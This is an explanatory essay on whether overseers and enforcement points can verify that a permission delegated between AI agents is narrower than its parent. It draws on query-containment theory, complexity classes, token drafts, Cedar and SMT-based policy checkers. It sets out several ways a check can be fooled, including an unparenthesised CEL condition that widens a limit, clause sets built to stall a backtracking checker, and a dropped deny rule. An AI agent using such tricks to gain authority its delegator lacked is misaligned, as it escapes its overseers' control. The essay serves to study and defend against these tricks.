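# Can an Overseer Decide Whether a Delegated Agent Permission Is Really Narrower?

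## What it means for a delegated permission to be narrower

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that chooses its own steps towards a goal and acts through tools, for example by querying databases, sending mail or calling other software. Agents also delegate parts of their work to other agents, which usually receive some permission to act along with the task. Many designs for controlling such systems require that this permission be no broader than the delegating agent's own. Often a program has to check this, and how well it can do so depends on the language in which people write the permissions. The check is trivial for some languages, can take impractically long for others, and for still others no program can get it right every time.

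Suppose a company's finance agent may read the invoices of customers in its assigned regions. It assigns a second agent to pursue late payments and lets that agent read overdue invoices. The finance agent's permission is the parent grant, and the permission it passes on is the child grant. Attenuation means making a child grant whose authority is equal to or less than the parent's. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) describes it as a narrowing by scope, time, resource or action.

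An enforcement point is the component that receives an agent's requests one at a time, checks the agent's grant, and permits or refuses each action. The overseer is the person or program that must accept or refuse the delegation itself. The overseer decides before the second agent has done anything, and so has to judge everything the child grant could permit.

### Every request, every state of the facts

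A request is a proposed action on a resource, such as reading invoice 101. The facts are the data that a policy uses. In this example, they are each customer's region, which invoices are overdue, and which regions the company has assigned to the finance agent. A policy is a set of machine-readable rules that determines whether each request is allowed in each state of the facts. Suppose the parent policy allows reading an invoice if its customer belongs to a region assigned to the finance agent. The finance agent currently covers North and East. Because most of the late payers are in North, it writes a child policy that allows reading an overdue invoice if its customer belongs to North.

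The delegated permission covers one region instead of two and adds a condition, so it is narrower on Monday. On Tuesday, the company moves North to a different agent.

| Invoice | Customer's region | Overdue | Child allows, both days | Parent allows, Monday (North, East) | Parent allows, Tuesday (East) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | North | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 102 | North | no | no | yes | no |
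| 103 | East | yes | no | yes | yes |

An overseer who compared the two grants on Monday's data would have approved the delegation, because every row of the table supported it. On Tuesday, the second agent can still read invoice 101, but the finance agent that gave it the permission cannot, even though nobody edited either policy.

The definition of containment rules this out by covering all the days at once. Write P(D) for the set of requests that a policy P allows when the facts are D. A child policy C is contained in a parent policy P if:

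for every state of the facts D, and every request q, if q is in C(D) then q is in P(D).

Containment must hold for every request and every state of the facts, so an overseer cannot establish it by testing only a sample of requests or only today's database. Refuting it takes just one state of the facts and one request that the child allows in that state and the parent does not. Tuesday's facts and invoice 101 are such a pair. Tools that compare policies return pairs of this kind. *Cedar* (2024) introduces an authorization language whose analyser, when it finds that two sets of policies differ, produces a concrete request and a store of facts on which they disagree.

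The child permission becomes safe if we change it slightly, so that it allows reading an invoice only when the invoice is overdue and its customer belongs to a region assigned to the finance agent. Whatever the facts are, any invoice that meets both conditions meets the second, which is the parent's condition. This argument does not depend on North, Monday or the number of invoices. It also holds no matter who changes the facts, which is important because the second agent may be able to change them.

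Database theorists have studied the same relation for decades under the name of query containment. In *Bag Semantics Query Containment* (2025), a "small" query is contained in a "big" one if, on every database, the big query returns everything the small one does. Their theorems carry over to permissions if policies take the place of queries and allowed requests take the place of answers. Containment only has to hold in every *possible* state of the facts, and constraints on a database can rule out some of the states one could write down. If the company's systems made it impossible to take North away from the finance agent, Tuesday's situation could not arise and the first version of the child would be contained. *Conjunctive Query Containment and Answering under Description Logics Constraints* shows that containment under constraints is decidable for one class of queries but becomes undecidable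 once the larger query may state that two things are different. An overseer who relies on a constraint also has to be sure that it will last as long as the grant.

### Four questions

Discussions of delegated permission tend to run together four questions that need different methods:

- Evaluation: does this policy allow this request, given the facts as they are now?
- Containment: is every request that the child allows also allowed by the parent, whatever the facts?
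- Strict narrowness: is the child contained in the parent, and the parent not contained in the child?
- Fit: is the child narrow enough for the task?

Strict narrowness adds little to containment. It requires that the parent's permission contain the child's and that the child's not contain the parent's. The repaired invoice policy is strictly narrower because an invoice might not yet be overdue, but on a day when every invoice is overdue, it gives access to exactly what the parent does. A design can also satisfy the strict version easily. *DelegateGuard* (2026) compares grants on five dimensions: purpose, data labels, operations, sinks (the places where data may go) and the number of further delegations allowed. A child may expand none of them and must shrink at least one. But the number of further delegations has to fall at every step anyway, so a child that keeps the parent's full reach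 over data and tools passes.

Whether a permission fits its task is a separate question from whether it is contained in its parent. A grant that allows nothing is contained in every parent but is useless. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) require both enough authority for the task and execution within the delegated bounds. They also point out that the least authority a task needs is undefined until someone has picked a plan. In their example, an assistant can prepare a report by processing approved records locally, or by pulling a broader dataset and sending it to a hosted analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it includes, but the first produces the report with less authority. Often there is also no second policy to compare with. Surapani and colleagues observe that a user who writes "triage these tickets" has stated a goal, from which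 no machine can derive the permitted operations, recipients and time limits.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) requires an agent that delegates a sub-task to restrict access to "the strict subset of resources required for that specific sub-task". This combines the requirements of containment, strictness and fit, which can conflict. If the sub-task needs every resource the parent has, no grant is both a strict subset and sufficient.

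### Why evaluation can be easy and containment impossible

A program evaluates a request by looking things up in one finite database. To establish containment, it has to cover every possible database, of every size, and there are infinitely many. The obvious procedure lists possible databases from the smallest upwards and tries every request on each. If the child permission allows something the parent doesn't, the search eventually finds it. If the child really is narrower, the search runs forever, and the overseer never learns whether a counterexample is still to come. For some policy languages, theorists have proved that if any counterexample exists, one exists within a known size, so the search can stop there. For others, they have proved that no program can settle every case.

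Evaluating a policy can be tractable even when no algorithm can always decide whether one policy is narrower than another. Datalog is a language of if-then rules over facts in which rules may refer to themselves, which makes it useful for describing groups inside groups. *Query Containment for Highly Expressive Datalog Fragments* (Bourhis, Krötzsch and Rudolph, 2014) describes Datalog as tractable to evaluate, measured by the size of the database, but undecidable to compare. First-order policies, which people write with and, or, not, "for all" and "there exists", show the same contrast. The University of Washington's *Finite Model Theory Lecture 5* (2025) places the evaluation of a fixed first-order query in one of the lowest complexity classes. It also cites Trakhtenbrot's theorem, by which no program can always tell whether a first-order formula is true in at least one finite database.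 A perfect containment check could tell by comparing the formula with a policy that refuses everything, so no such check exists for first-order policies.

Containment does not seem to be decidable when evaluation is undecidable. *Containment for Rule-Based Ontology-Mediated Queries* (2017) proves this for one broad family, queries that come with background rules.

Even specialists can confuse the two questions. Zhou and Zhang propose that everything an implementation permits should fall within the approved policy. They write that a program can check this when both sides use "a decidable fragment, such as Datalog or finite-domain predicates", given some further conditions on the tools. This is right for finite-domain predicates, and for Datalog if the facts are fixed or no rule refers to itself. It is wrong when two policies with self-referring rules must be compared under all possible facts,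 which is the overseer's situation.

### What a check can promise, and what it costs

A sound check returns "narrower" only when the child is contained in the parent. An unsound check lets an agent hold authority that its delegator never had. A complete check returns "narrower" whenever the child is contained in the parent, and an incomplete one blocks legitimate work. Either property is easy to get alone, because a program that refuses every delegation is sound and one that accepts every delegation is complete.

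A question is decidable if some program always halts with the right yes or no answer. For containment, that program would be a single check that is sound, complete and certain to finish. If containment is undecidable, no such program can exist, however fast the hardware. Someone may still be able to prove that a particular child is narrower than a particular parent, as with the repaired invoice policy, and a program can still be right about many pairs. Designers who need an answer usually keep soundness and give up completeness.

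Decidable questions can still take too much computation to answer. Complexity theorists measure a problem by how the best program's work grows with the size of the input, taking the hardest inputs of each size. For containment, the input is the pair of policies, so the size of the database does not affect this measure. We write n for the size of the policies and assume a machine that performs a billion steps a second.

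Problems solvable in polynomial time, or P, where the number of steps grows like n² or n³, count as tractable. At n = 60, n³ is 216,000 steps, which takes well under a millisecond at a billion steps per second. Exponential time covers growth such as 2ⁿ, which takes about 36 years at the same size and speed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* notes that a 60-digit binary number already exceeds the estimated age of the universe in seconds. In double exponential time, the exponent itself grows exponentially, as in 2 to the power 2ⁿ. This takes more than 36 years at n = 6, and at n = 8 the number of steps exceeds the age of the universe in Planck times (roughly 10⁻⁴³ seconds each).

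Three further classes lie between polynomial and exponential time. In an NP problem, every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time, though finding the proof may take a very long search. In a coNP problem, every "no" has such a proof. If a containment question is in coNP, a child that exceeds its parent always does so on some small example, which an overseer can verify quickly once shown it. PSPACE covers problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, although it may reuse that memory for an exponentially long time. Most theorists believe the hardest problems in these three classes lie outside P, but nobody has proved it. No known exact method solves them in polynomial time on all inputs.

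These results apply to the worst policies of a given size. Policies are short compared with the databases they govern, and modern solvers handle many large NP and coNP problems quickly, so NP-completeness or coNP-completeness need not stop an overseer. A double exponential bound is a much greater concern.

### The subset rule in designs from 2026

System designers have started to write "child is a subset of parent" into their architectures as an invariant, a condition that must always hold. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) states it for packaged agent skills that call other skills, and derives by induction that authority can only shrink along a chain of delegations. Because containment carries over from link to link, an overseer needs to compare each child only with its immediate parent. But if the overseer wrongly accepts one child as narrower, the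 guarantee is lost for every agent further down the chain.

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, requires each delegated set of capabilities to be a subset of the parent's, and has the system enforce this at delegation. A policy clause that would widen the child's set counts as malformed. Each capability combines a resource, an operation, a list of predicates that the action must satisfy and an expiry time. Taken as plain set membership, the subset test would refuse the repaired invoice delegation, because the parent's set holds "read invoices, if the region is assigned", and "read invoices, if the region is assigned and the invoice is overdue" is a different item. To accept the delegation, a program has to work out that one list of predicates implies the other under all possible facts, which is containment again. Tallam reports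 that a reference implementation preserved attenuation in every trial and adjudicated actions in single-digit microseconds. That timing is for evaluation, so it doesn't show how long comparing predicates would take.

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) is more explicit about the difficulty. Its invariant is that a child's scope, budget or lifetime cannot exceed the parent's unless an independent authority grants more. Budgets and lifetimes are numbers, so they are easy to compare. For scopes, Sharma and Shah write that the subset relation "is semantic", and their example is that permission to read customer case 123 is narrower than permission to read all support records. Each profile of the architecture (a version adapted to a particular setting) must define how to compare its scopes. Even the example holds only if case 123 is, and remains, a support record.

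Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, reach the same point from relationship-based access control, where a permission follows from links such as ownership or folder membership. They write that attenuation needs a semantic ordering over scopes, which they leave to the policy designer because such orderings are specific to each domain. This leaves the designer with the whole difficulty. If scopes are policies that consult facts, the ordering is containment, and how hard it is to check depends on what the policy language can express. The current drafts for delegation tokens avoid most of this difficulty by using a very small language of tool lists and numeric limits, which a program can compare item by item.

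## Grants written as lists of tools and limits

*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes one such token, a signed file that lists the tools an agent may call and limits the arguments it may pass to them. An argument is a value that goes with a call, such as the path of a file to read. The token builds on OAuth, a framework that lets users give software limited access to their accounts. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that Niyikiza submitted as an individual to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the Internet's technical standards. It is not a standard. The current version dates from June 2026 and expires on 17 December.

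The first token in a chain comes from an issuer that the enforcement points trust. An agent that holds a token can write and sign a child token on its own machine, without contacting the issuer, until the chain reaches its maximum length. When the last agent makes a request, it presents the whole chain, and the enforcement point compares every child with its parent before permitting anything. The enforcement point is therefore also the overseer, and it checks a delegation only when the agent that received it tries to use it. An agent can sign a child token broader than its own grant, but the enforcement point will refuse any chain that includes it.

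The limits in these tokens are fixed values that never refer to facts in a database, so the enforcement point only has to compare the calls that the two tokens allow.

### Nine kinds of limit

Niyikiza calls a limit on an argument a constraint and defines nine types. The last column shows what a child may substitute for each type of parent constraint.

| Parent's constraint | The argument must | Constraints the child may use instead |
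|---|---|---|
| `exact` | equal one value | `exact` with the same value |
| `range` | be a number within optional bounds | `range` with bounds at least as tight, or `exact` with a number inside |
| `one_of` | be on a list | `one_of` with no new values, or `exact` with a listed value |
| `not_one_of` | not be on a list | `not_one_of` that excludes at least the same values |
| `contains` | be a list that includes every required element | `contains` that requires at least the same elements |
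| `subset` | be a list made up only of allowed elements | `subset` with no new allowed elements |
| `wildcard` | be anything | any constraint |
| `all` | satisfy every clause inside | `all`, with a separate child clause implying each parent clause |
| `any` | satisfy at least one clause inside | `any`, with each child clause implying some parent clause |

The enforcement point must reject every other combination, even if the child's constraint is plainly narrower. The permitted combinations are sound for simple reasons. For example, any number between 2 and 4 also lies between 1 and 5. Niyikiza also reports that bounded model checking, which tries every case up to a fixed size, found no counterexamples with up to 8 constraints and 8 values. The formal verification is still in progress.

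The enforcement point compares each argument separately. This is as accurate as comparing whole calls, because the constraints on different arguments do not interact. If the child accepts a file path that the parent rejects, a call with that path is a counterexample as long as the child accepts some value for each of the other arguments. But for the same reason, a token cannot make the limit on one argument depend on the value of another, for instance to allow large payments only to one supplier.

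### The two-file example

In Niyikiza's example, the parent token gives an agent two tools for an hour. The agent may use `read_file` to open either of two quarterly reports and may use `search_index` without constraints. Two minutes later, the agent makes a child token that lets a second agent open only the third-quarter report, for 30 minutes.

| | Parent | Child | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
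| Tools | `read_file`, `search_index` | `read_file` | the parent has every tool the child has |
| Argument names for `read_file` | `path` | `path` | the names are the same |
| Constraint on `path` | one of the Q3 and Q4 reports | exactly the Q3 report | the child's value is on the parent's list |
| Expiry, in seconds after the parent's issue | 3,600 | 1,920 | the child expires no later |
| Position in the chain | 0, maximum 3 | 1, maximum 3 | the position rises by one and the maximum does not rise |

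The child meets every requirement. The enforcement point also checks that the holder of the parent token signed the child, and that the child contains a cryptographic fingerprint of that parent. Without the fingerprint, someone could attach the child to a different grant held by the same agent.

The child may leave out `search_index` because an agent without that tool cannot search, and the parent allows all of its remaining calls. Leaving out an argument name is different, because Niyikiza treats arguments as a closed world. Once a tool has at least one constraint, a call must supply every constrained argument and no others. Another example in the draft allows `search_index` only two queries and a `limit` of at most 100. Suppose a child keeps the constraint on `query` and drops the one on `limit`.

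| Call to `search_index` | Parent | Child |
|---|---|---|
| query "public filings", limit 50 | allows | refuses, because it does not name `limit` |
| query "public filings", no limit | refuses, because `limit` is missing | allows |

The child now allows calls that the parent does not, and the two grants have no searches in common. Adding an argument name has the same effect, so the names must match exactly unless the parent places no constraints on the tool. In that case the parent accepts any arguments, and the child may add any constraints.

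Suppose the finance agent from the earlier example has a token that lets it call the tool `read_invoice` with the region North or East. It wants to give the second agent a token with the region North and the status "overdue". Under this rule, the enforcement point rejects the child token because the parent token does not name `status`. The delegation would be possible only if the issuer had foreseen it and included `status` in the parent token with a wildcard.

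Even then, the tokens would list region names, not the rule "regions assigned to the finance agent". When the company moves North to a different agent on Tuesday, both tokens still allow North. The child token is still narrower than its parent, but both are out of date. The draft does not define a way to revoke a token early, so the company has to wait for them to expire. Niyikiza recommends that the last token in a chain be valid for only about as long as a single tool call.

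### Pairing the clauses of "all"

If parent and child both use `all`, the enforcement point must pair each parent clause with a distinct child clause that implies it. The child may have extra clauses, because they only narrow the grant.

Pairing the clauses in order can fail even when a full pairing exists. Suppose the parent requires "at most 10" and "at most 5", and the child requires "at most 4" and "at most 8". The child's "at most 4" implies both parent clauses. If the program pairs it with "at most 10", only "at most 8" is left for "at most 5", and 8 is too high. The program has to pair "at most 8" with "at most 10" and "at most 4" with "at most 5" instead. Niyikiza's pseudocode finds this pairing by backtracking. It undoes its latest choice and tries the next one until it has a full pairing or no choices left.

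The backtracking program can take a very long time to run out of choices. Suppose the parent has twenty clauses, nineteen with limits of 100 or more and then "at most 1". The child has twenty clauses with limits from 2 to 21. Each child clause implies all of the first nineteen parent clauses, but none implies the last. The program tries every way to pair the first nineteen before it stops. That is 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ attempts, which would take 77 years at a billion per second. Twenty clauses fit well within the draft's suggested limits of 64 constraints per tool and 64 KB per token. An agent that holds an unconstrained tool could sign both tokens itself to stall an enforcement point.

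Matching algorithms avoid this. Niyikiza permits implementers to use one called Hopcroft-Karp, but does not require it. The algorithm starts with a partial pairing and looks for chains of swaps that make room for another pair, like the exchange of "at most 4" and "at most 8" above. Once no such chain exists, the pairing is as large as possible, so the program doesn't need to try other orders. The number of steps grows with the number of possible pairs times the square root of the number of clauses, and is roughly 2,500 in the twenty-clause case. Clauses can contain further clauses, but the program never has to compare the same parent clause and child clause twice, so the whole check still runs in polynomial time.

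Soundness does not require the rule against using a child clause twice. If each parent clause follows from some child clause, then every value that passes the child also passes the parent, even if a single child clause implies all the parent clauses. Without the rule, the program could search for a child clause for each parent clause separately and would not have to solve a matching problem.

### Narrower grants that the enforcement point rejects

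The same rule causes false rejections. Suppose the parent requires "at most 10 and at most 20", which amounts to "at most 10", and the child requires "at most 5". The child is narrower, but the enforcement point rejects it if it is written as a plain `range`, because a `range` may not replace an `all`. Writing it as an `all` with one clause also fails, because one clause cannot pair with two. The delegating agent can get the same limit accepted by writing "at most 5 and at most 20".

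A parent that uses `any` can cause a different problem. Suppose the parent accepts "1 to 5 or 5 to 10" and the child accepts 1 to 10. Both accept the same numbers, so the child is contained in the parent. But a plain `range` may not replace an `any` either. If the child wraps its range in an `any`, the enforcement point compares "1 to 10" with each of the parent's ranges separately and finds that it fits inside neither. Here too, the agent can rewrite the child, by copying the parent's two ranges.

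Some narrower grants are rejected however they are written. Suppose a parent may post to any chat channel except #board and #legal, a limit the issuer has written as `not_one_of`. A child that may post only to #billing is narrower, but neither `exact` nor `one_of` may replace `not_one_of`. The child can only exclude more channels, and no finite list of exclusions rules out every possible name except #billing. The agent then has to ask the issuer for a new token or let the second agent post almost anywhere. A false rejection can therefore lead to a broader delegation than the agent first proposed. Niyikiza warns of a similar effect when issuers set the maximum chain length too low, "increasing pressure to reuse broader tokens directly".

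The issuer can prevent the channel problem by putting the exclusion in a single-clause `all`. The child can then keep that clause and add a second allowing only #billing.

An exact comparison of numeric constraints would take little computation. The result of checking a number can change only at the values that appear in the constraints. To compare "1 to 5 or 5 to 10" with "1 to 10", a program can test 1, 5 and 10, one number in each gap between them, and one beyond each end. If the parent accepts every test number that the child accepts, the child's range is contained in the parent's. A similar test works for single strings.

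Containment is harder to check when an argument is itself a list. Suppose a mail tool takes a list of recipients, and the parent accepts a list if it contains Ann or if it includes nobody except Bob. The child accepts any list drawn from Ann and Bob. The child is contained in the parent, because a list that includes Ann meets the first condition and a list without her meets the second. Niyikiza's rules reject the child because neither parent condition is enough alone. With n possible recipients, there are 2ⁿ combinations of people who may be on the list, and deciding such cases exactly is coNP-complete. The rules keep the check fast by leaving out this kind of case analysis.

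### Designs without nested conditions

A second Internet-Draft avoids the problem by leaving out `all` and `any`. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) proposes a token called the Agent Delegation Chain, which is intended to converge with Niyikiza's. The September 2026 version lists permitted operations under dotted names such as "crm.read", where "crm" stands for a customer database. A name may end in a wildcard that covers everything below it. "crm.*" covers "crm.read", "crm.x.y.z" and "crm.x.*", but not "crmx.read", because the wildcard stands for whole segments between dots. A child is acceptable only if each of its names is covered by some name in the parent.

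Comparing names one at a time does not cause false rejections here, as long as new operations can be added. Suppose the parent lists "crm.read" and "crm.write", and the child lists "crm.*". Even if these are the only two operations today, the enforcement point is right to reject the child, because if the company later added "crm.delete", the child would allow it but the parent would not.

Asor's limits include ceilings and floors on numbers, lists of permitted or excluded values, prefixes, and ranks, which are positions in a fixed order. One example ranks the places where data may go as none, internal and any, so a parent with "any" can give a child "internal". These limits apply to the whole grant, not to a single tool. The child must keep every limit in the parent at least as tight, because a missing limit allows any value, but it may also add new limits. The finance agent could therefore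 limit a child grant to the status "overdue" even if its own grant did not limit status. Niyikiza's closed world forbids this kind of addition.

The two drafts also differ in how they define the comparison. Niyikiza lists each pair of constraint types that an enforcement point may accept. Asor requires the parent's limit to allow every value that the child's limit allows, and gives examples for maximums, minimums, ranks and lists of permitted values. This rule seems to allow #billing under "any channel except #board and #legal", but two implementers could read it differently. In Asor, the delegating software builds the child by taking the tighter of the parent's limit and the requested one. If the parent allows 5,000 rows and the second agent asks for 10,000, the agent gets 5,000. The enforcement point still compares each child with its parent afterwards.

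*DelegateGuard* uses an even simpler language with five dimensions. Purposes are strings with slashes, and a child's purpose must equal the parent's or extend it after a slash. The child's data labels, operations and sinks must be subsets of the parent's. In one example, an orchestrating agent has permission to summarise a confidential contract. It may read, transform and transmit the text, delegate work, and send data to the user or an internal destination. It creates a formatting agent with the purpose "contract.summarize/format", which may transform and transmit the text but send it only to the user. If the orchestrator tries to add an external web address as a sink, the monitor refuses the delegation before the formatting agent has proposed any action.

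These set comparisons are quick. They can reject a narrower grant only if the child allows nothing at all or breaks the rule that the number of further delegations must fall at every step. But a single grant permits every combination of its operations and sinks, so the orchestrator would need two grants to let an agent transmit to the user and write only transformed text to the internal destination.

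### Regular expressions and CEL

The first version of Niyikiza's draft, from March 2026, had thirteen core constraint types. By June, four were gone: regular expressions, CEL expressions, file-name patterns and a general "not". A regular expression describes a set of strings, such as "report-" followed by any digit. CEL, the Common Expression Language, can express conditions such as "amount < 10000".

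The March version avoided comparing the meaning of either. A child had to copy its parent's regular expression character for character or replace it with one exact value that matched it. So a child could not narrow "report-" followed by any digit to "report-" followed by a digit from 0 to 4. Deciding such cases exactly is PSPACE-complete even for basic regular expressions, and the draft let each implementation choose its own dialect.

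For CEL, the child had to copy the parent's expression word for word inside parentheses and add further conditions with "and", each in its own parentheses. This resembles macaroons, an older kind of token that holders narrow by appending conditions. The parentheses were necessary for soundness. Niyikiza gives this example of a child written without them, where && means "and" and || means "or":

`(amount < 10000) && true || amount < 1000000`

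The child begins with a copy of the parent's condition, so a careless check would accept it. But CEL applies "and" before "or", so the expression allows any amount below 1,000,000, a hundred times the parent's limit. The enforcement point could catch this by counting brackets, without interpreting the expression. The same method rejected "amount < 5000" as a replacement for "amount < 10000", although the agent could write "(amount < 10000) && (amount < 5000)" instead.

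In June, Niyikiza restricted the core to types with simple, deterministic rules and moved richer conditions to optional extensions, each of which must include a sound method of comparison. This removed some useful grants from the core. In the two-file example, the March parent token allowed files in the /data folder through the pattern "/data/*", but the June token has to name both reports. An issuer now needs an extension to grant access to a folder, and any enforcement point that does not support that extension must refuse the request.

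## Conditions combined with and, or and not

Cloud access policies can express much more than these tokens. A policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or denies requests that meet certain conditions. The conditions refer to attributes of the request, such as who is making it, which file it concerns or which network it comes from. People can combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not".

A request succeeds only if at least one allow rule matches it and no deny rule does. If A is the set of requests that match an allow rule, and D is the set that match a deny rule, the effective permission is A minus D.

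To decide containment, a program can search for a counterexample directly. It writes one formula in which the attributes of the request are the unknowns:

(some child allow rule matches) and (no child deny rule matches) and (no parent allow rule matches, or some parent deny rule matches)

A formula is satisfiable if some values of its unknowns make it true. Here, those values describe a request that the child allows and the parent refuses. If the formula is unsatisfiable, there is no such request, and the child is contained in the parent.

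### A missing deny rule

*Access Control Verification for Everyone* (2020), slides from the cloud provider Amazon Web Services, shows a policy with two rules. The first allows one account to read any object in the storage folder "my-bucket". The second denies every action on that folder unless the request comes from the private network "vpc-abc". Suppose an agent under this account holds the policy as its parent grant. It writes a child grant for a second agent under the same account, copying the allow rule but leaving out the deny rule.

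Every rule in the child is also in the parent, so a program that compared the two lists item by item would accept the delegation. The formula gives a different answer. Write r for "the account reads an object in my-bucket" and v for "the request comes from vpc-abc". The child allows r, and the parent allows r and v. A counterexample has to satisfy "r and not (r and v)", which simplifies to "r and not v". Any read from a different network will do:

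| Read of my-bucket/payroll.csv from vpc-xyz | Allow rule matches | Deny rule matches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | yes | yes | refused |
| Child | yes | there is none | allowed |

Removing an allow rule can only narrow a policy, but removing a deny rule can widen it.

The parent's deny rules are the easier part of the comparison if the child has no deny rules and each rule is a plain list of conditions joined by "and". For each pair of a parent deny rule and a child allow rule, the program checks that no request matches both. The parent's allow rules are harder because several of them together may cover a child allow rule that none of them covers alone.

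### Covering every name with patterns

Suppose file names consist only of the letters 0 and 1, and "?" in a pattern stands for either letter. The parent has two allow rules, one for files that match "0?" and one for files that match "1?". The child has one, for files that match "??". Neither parent pattern covers the child's by itself, because "0?" misses 10 and 11, and "1?" misses 00 and 01. Together they cover all four names that match "??", so the child is contained in the parent.

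With longer names and more patterns, this becomes a well-known hard problem. A formula is in disjunctive normal form (DNF) if it is a list of cases joined by "or", where each case is a list of conditions joined by "and", some of them negated. It is a tautology if it is true whichever conditions hold. To turn a DNF formula into a parent policy, we write one pattern for each case, with one position for each condition. The position holds 1 if the case requires the condition, 0 if the case requires its negation, and "?" if the case does not mention it. With three conditions x, y and z:

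| Case in the formula | Pattern in the parent policy |
|---|---|
| x and not y | 10? |
| y and z | ?11 |
| not x | 0?? |

Each three-letter name now stands for one way the conditions could turn out, and it matches a pattern exactly when the corresponding case is true. The name 110, which stands for x and y true and z false, matches none of the three patterns, so the formula is false there. A child that allows "???" is therefore not contained in this parent. If we add the case "x and not z", its pattern "1?0" covers 110. The four patterns then cover all eight names, so the formula is a tautology.

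The translation takes a single pass over the formula, so a fast program for containment would also give a fast program for DNF tautology, which is coNP-complete. Containment is therefore at least as hard as any problem in coNP. It is no harder, because a counterexample is a single name that a program can quickly compare with every pattern. The same problem arises for requests with many yes-or-no attributes, not only for artificial names made of 0s and 1s.

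The question is still decidable, because n yes-or-no attributes give 2ⁿ kinds of request and a program can check them all. This may take a long time when n is large.

### Regular expressions

The argument that a counterexample is short and easy to check fails for regular expressions. Suppose the child allows any name made of one or more letters "a". The parent has four allow rules, for names whose length is not a multiple of 2, of 3, of 5 and of 7. Each rule is a short expression, such as `(aaa)*(a|aa)` for 3, which means any number of groups of three letters followed by one or two more. The parent does not allow a name made of the letter "a" if its length is a multiple of all four numbers, so the shortest counterexample has 210 letters. Adding two more short rules, for 11 and 13, increases its length to 30,030 letters.

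A counterexample can therefore be exponentially longer than the policies, and deciding containment for ordinary regular expressions is PSPACE-complete. A program can build a candidate name one letter at a time and remember only which positions in the expressions it could have reached. That takes little memory, but there are exponentially many possible combinations of positions.

### What an SMT solver does

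Programs that compare policies usually pass the formula to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. The theories are rules about numbers, strings, sets and other kinds of data. The solver first treats each condition as a yes-or-no unknown and looks for a combination of answers that makes the formula true. It then checks whether actual values could produce that combination.

Suppose a child allows refunds below $500 and its parent allows refunds below $1,000. In a counterexample, "below 500" must be true and "below 1,000" must be false. That combination satisfies the formula's "and", "or" and "not" structure, but no number is below 500 without also being below 1,000. The solver records the combination as impossible, looks for another and finds none, so the formula is unsatisfiable and the child is contained in the parent.

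A search can also end with a counterexample. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a shop whose agent may apply a bulk discount to orders of at least 50 items, unless the order includes a limited-edition product. Someone changes the exception to "includes a limited-edition product and has more than 200 items". The extra condition looks like a restriction, but it shrinks the exception and so widens the permission. If the old policy is the parent and the new one the child, the formula simplifies to:

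(at least 50 items) and (includes a limited-edition product) and not (more than 200 items)

For any quantity from 50 to 200, the old policy refuses the order and the new one allows it. AWS gives the example of 73 units.

Each conflict that a solver records can rule out many other combinations, so the solver rarely has to check all 2ⁿ. But it can still run out of time or return "unknown", and an overseer needs a rule for those cases.

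### Margrave and Zelkova

In 2005, Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues presented Margrave, a tool that compares access policies automatically. *Cedar* describes it as offering sound change-impact analysis for a limited subset of XACML, a policy language based on XML. Change-impact analysis finds the requests whose outcome changes when someone edits a policy. Margrave did this with decision diagrams, a kind of flow chart in which each step tests one condition and each path ends in a decision. Two diagrams can be merged into one whose paths end in pairs of decisions. A path that ends in "parent refuses, child allows" describes a set of counterexamples to the claim that the child's policy is narrower. However, a diagram can grow exponentially with the number of conditions.

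Amazon's tool Zelkova uses an SMT solver instead. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues introduced it in 2018 in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*. Zelkova translates policies written in AWS's access language into formulas, compares what the policies allow and checks properties that customers care about. Backes and colleagues write that it solves a PSPACE-complete problem. Such comparisons are so hard in the worst case because the formulas contain conditions on strings and regular expressions.

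AWS runs Zelkova constantly despite the worst case. Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, puts its use at a billion calls a day, or about 11,600 per second on average. An earlier AWS article, *One-Click Formal Methods*, reported that AWS's access and network tools together were used millions of times a day. AWS could hardly sustain such volumes if customers' policies were often close to the worst case. IAM Access Analyzer, another AWS service, uses the same technique. According to *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, it summarises a complicated policy as a short list of statements about who has access.

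Torlak describes Zelkova's encoding as sound but not complete, so an overseer who used it would refuse some children that are narrower. The AWS language is also fairly simple, with no store of facts about users and files, no nested groups and no nested expressions.

### Cedar

AWS designed its newer policy language, Cedar, so that an exact comparison is always possible in principle. Cedar combines its "permit" and "forbid" rules as allow minus deny, but its conditions can also refer to stored attributes of people and things, such as a file's owner, and to their membership in groups. A schema lists the types of people and things and the attributes each type has.

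Cedar's translator represents each attribute as a function whose values the solver can set freely, so one formula covers every possible store of facts. In Cedar, the parent's condition could be that the finance agent's list of assigned regions contains the invoice's region. The first version of the child requires that the region is North and the invoice is overdue. The solver can refute containment by choosing a list without North and an overdue invoice from North, which is what happened on Tuesday. The repaired child keeps the parent's condition and adds "overdue", so no choice of facts refutes containment.

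Group membership is more difficult. If the solver may choose it freely, it can put Team A inside Team B and Team B inside Team A. Cedar does not allow such loops, so a counterexample that relies on one is a false alarm. Rules for all teams, such as "no team is inside itself", would exclude the loops, but "for all" is a quantifier, and *Cedar* reports that quantifiers make the encoding undecidable and cause time-outs. A policy's expressions refer to only a limited number of people and things, so the translator writes the rules out for these alone, without quantifiers. This is enough to exclude every false alarm.

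The method works because Cedar leaves out features that other policy languages have:

- There are no general loops, and authors cannot define their own recursive relations. Membership in nested groups is built in.
- A condition can test whether something belongs to a given set or group, but it cannot search all stored records for one with some property.
- Text conditions can use wildcards, as in "*.png", but not regular expressions.
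- Numbers can be added, subtracted and compared, but multiplied only by a constant.
- The translator accepts only policies that pass a type check against the schema.

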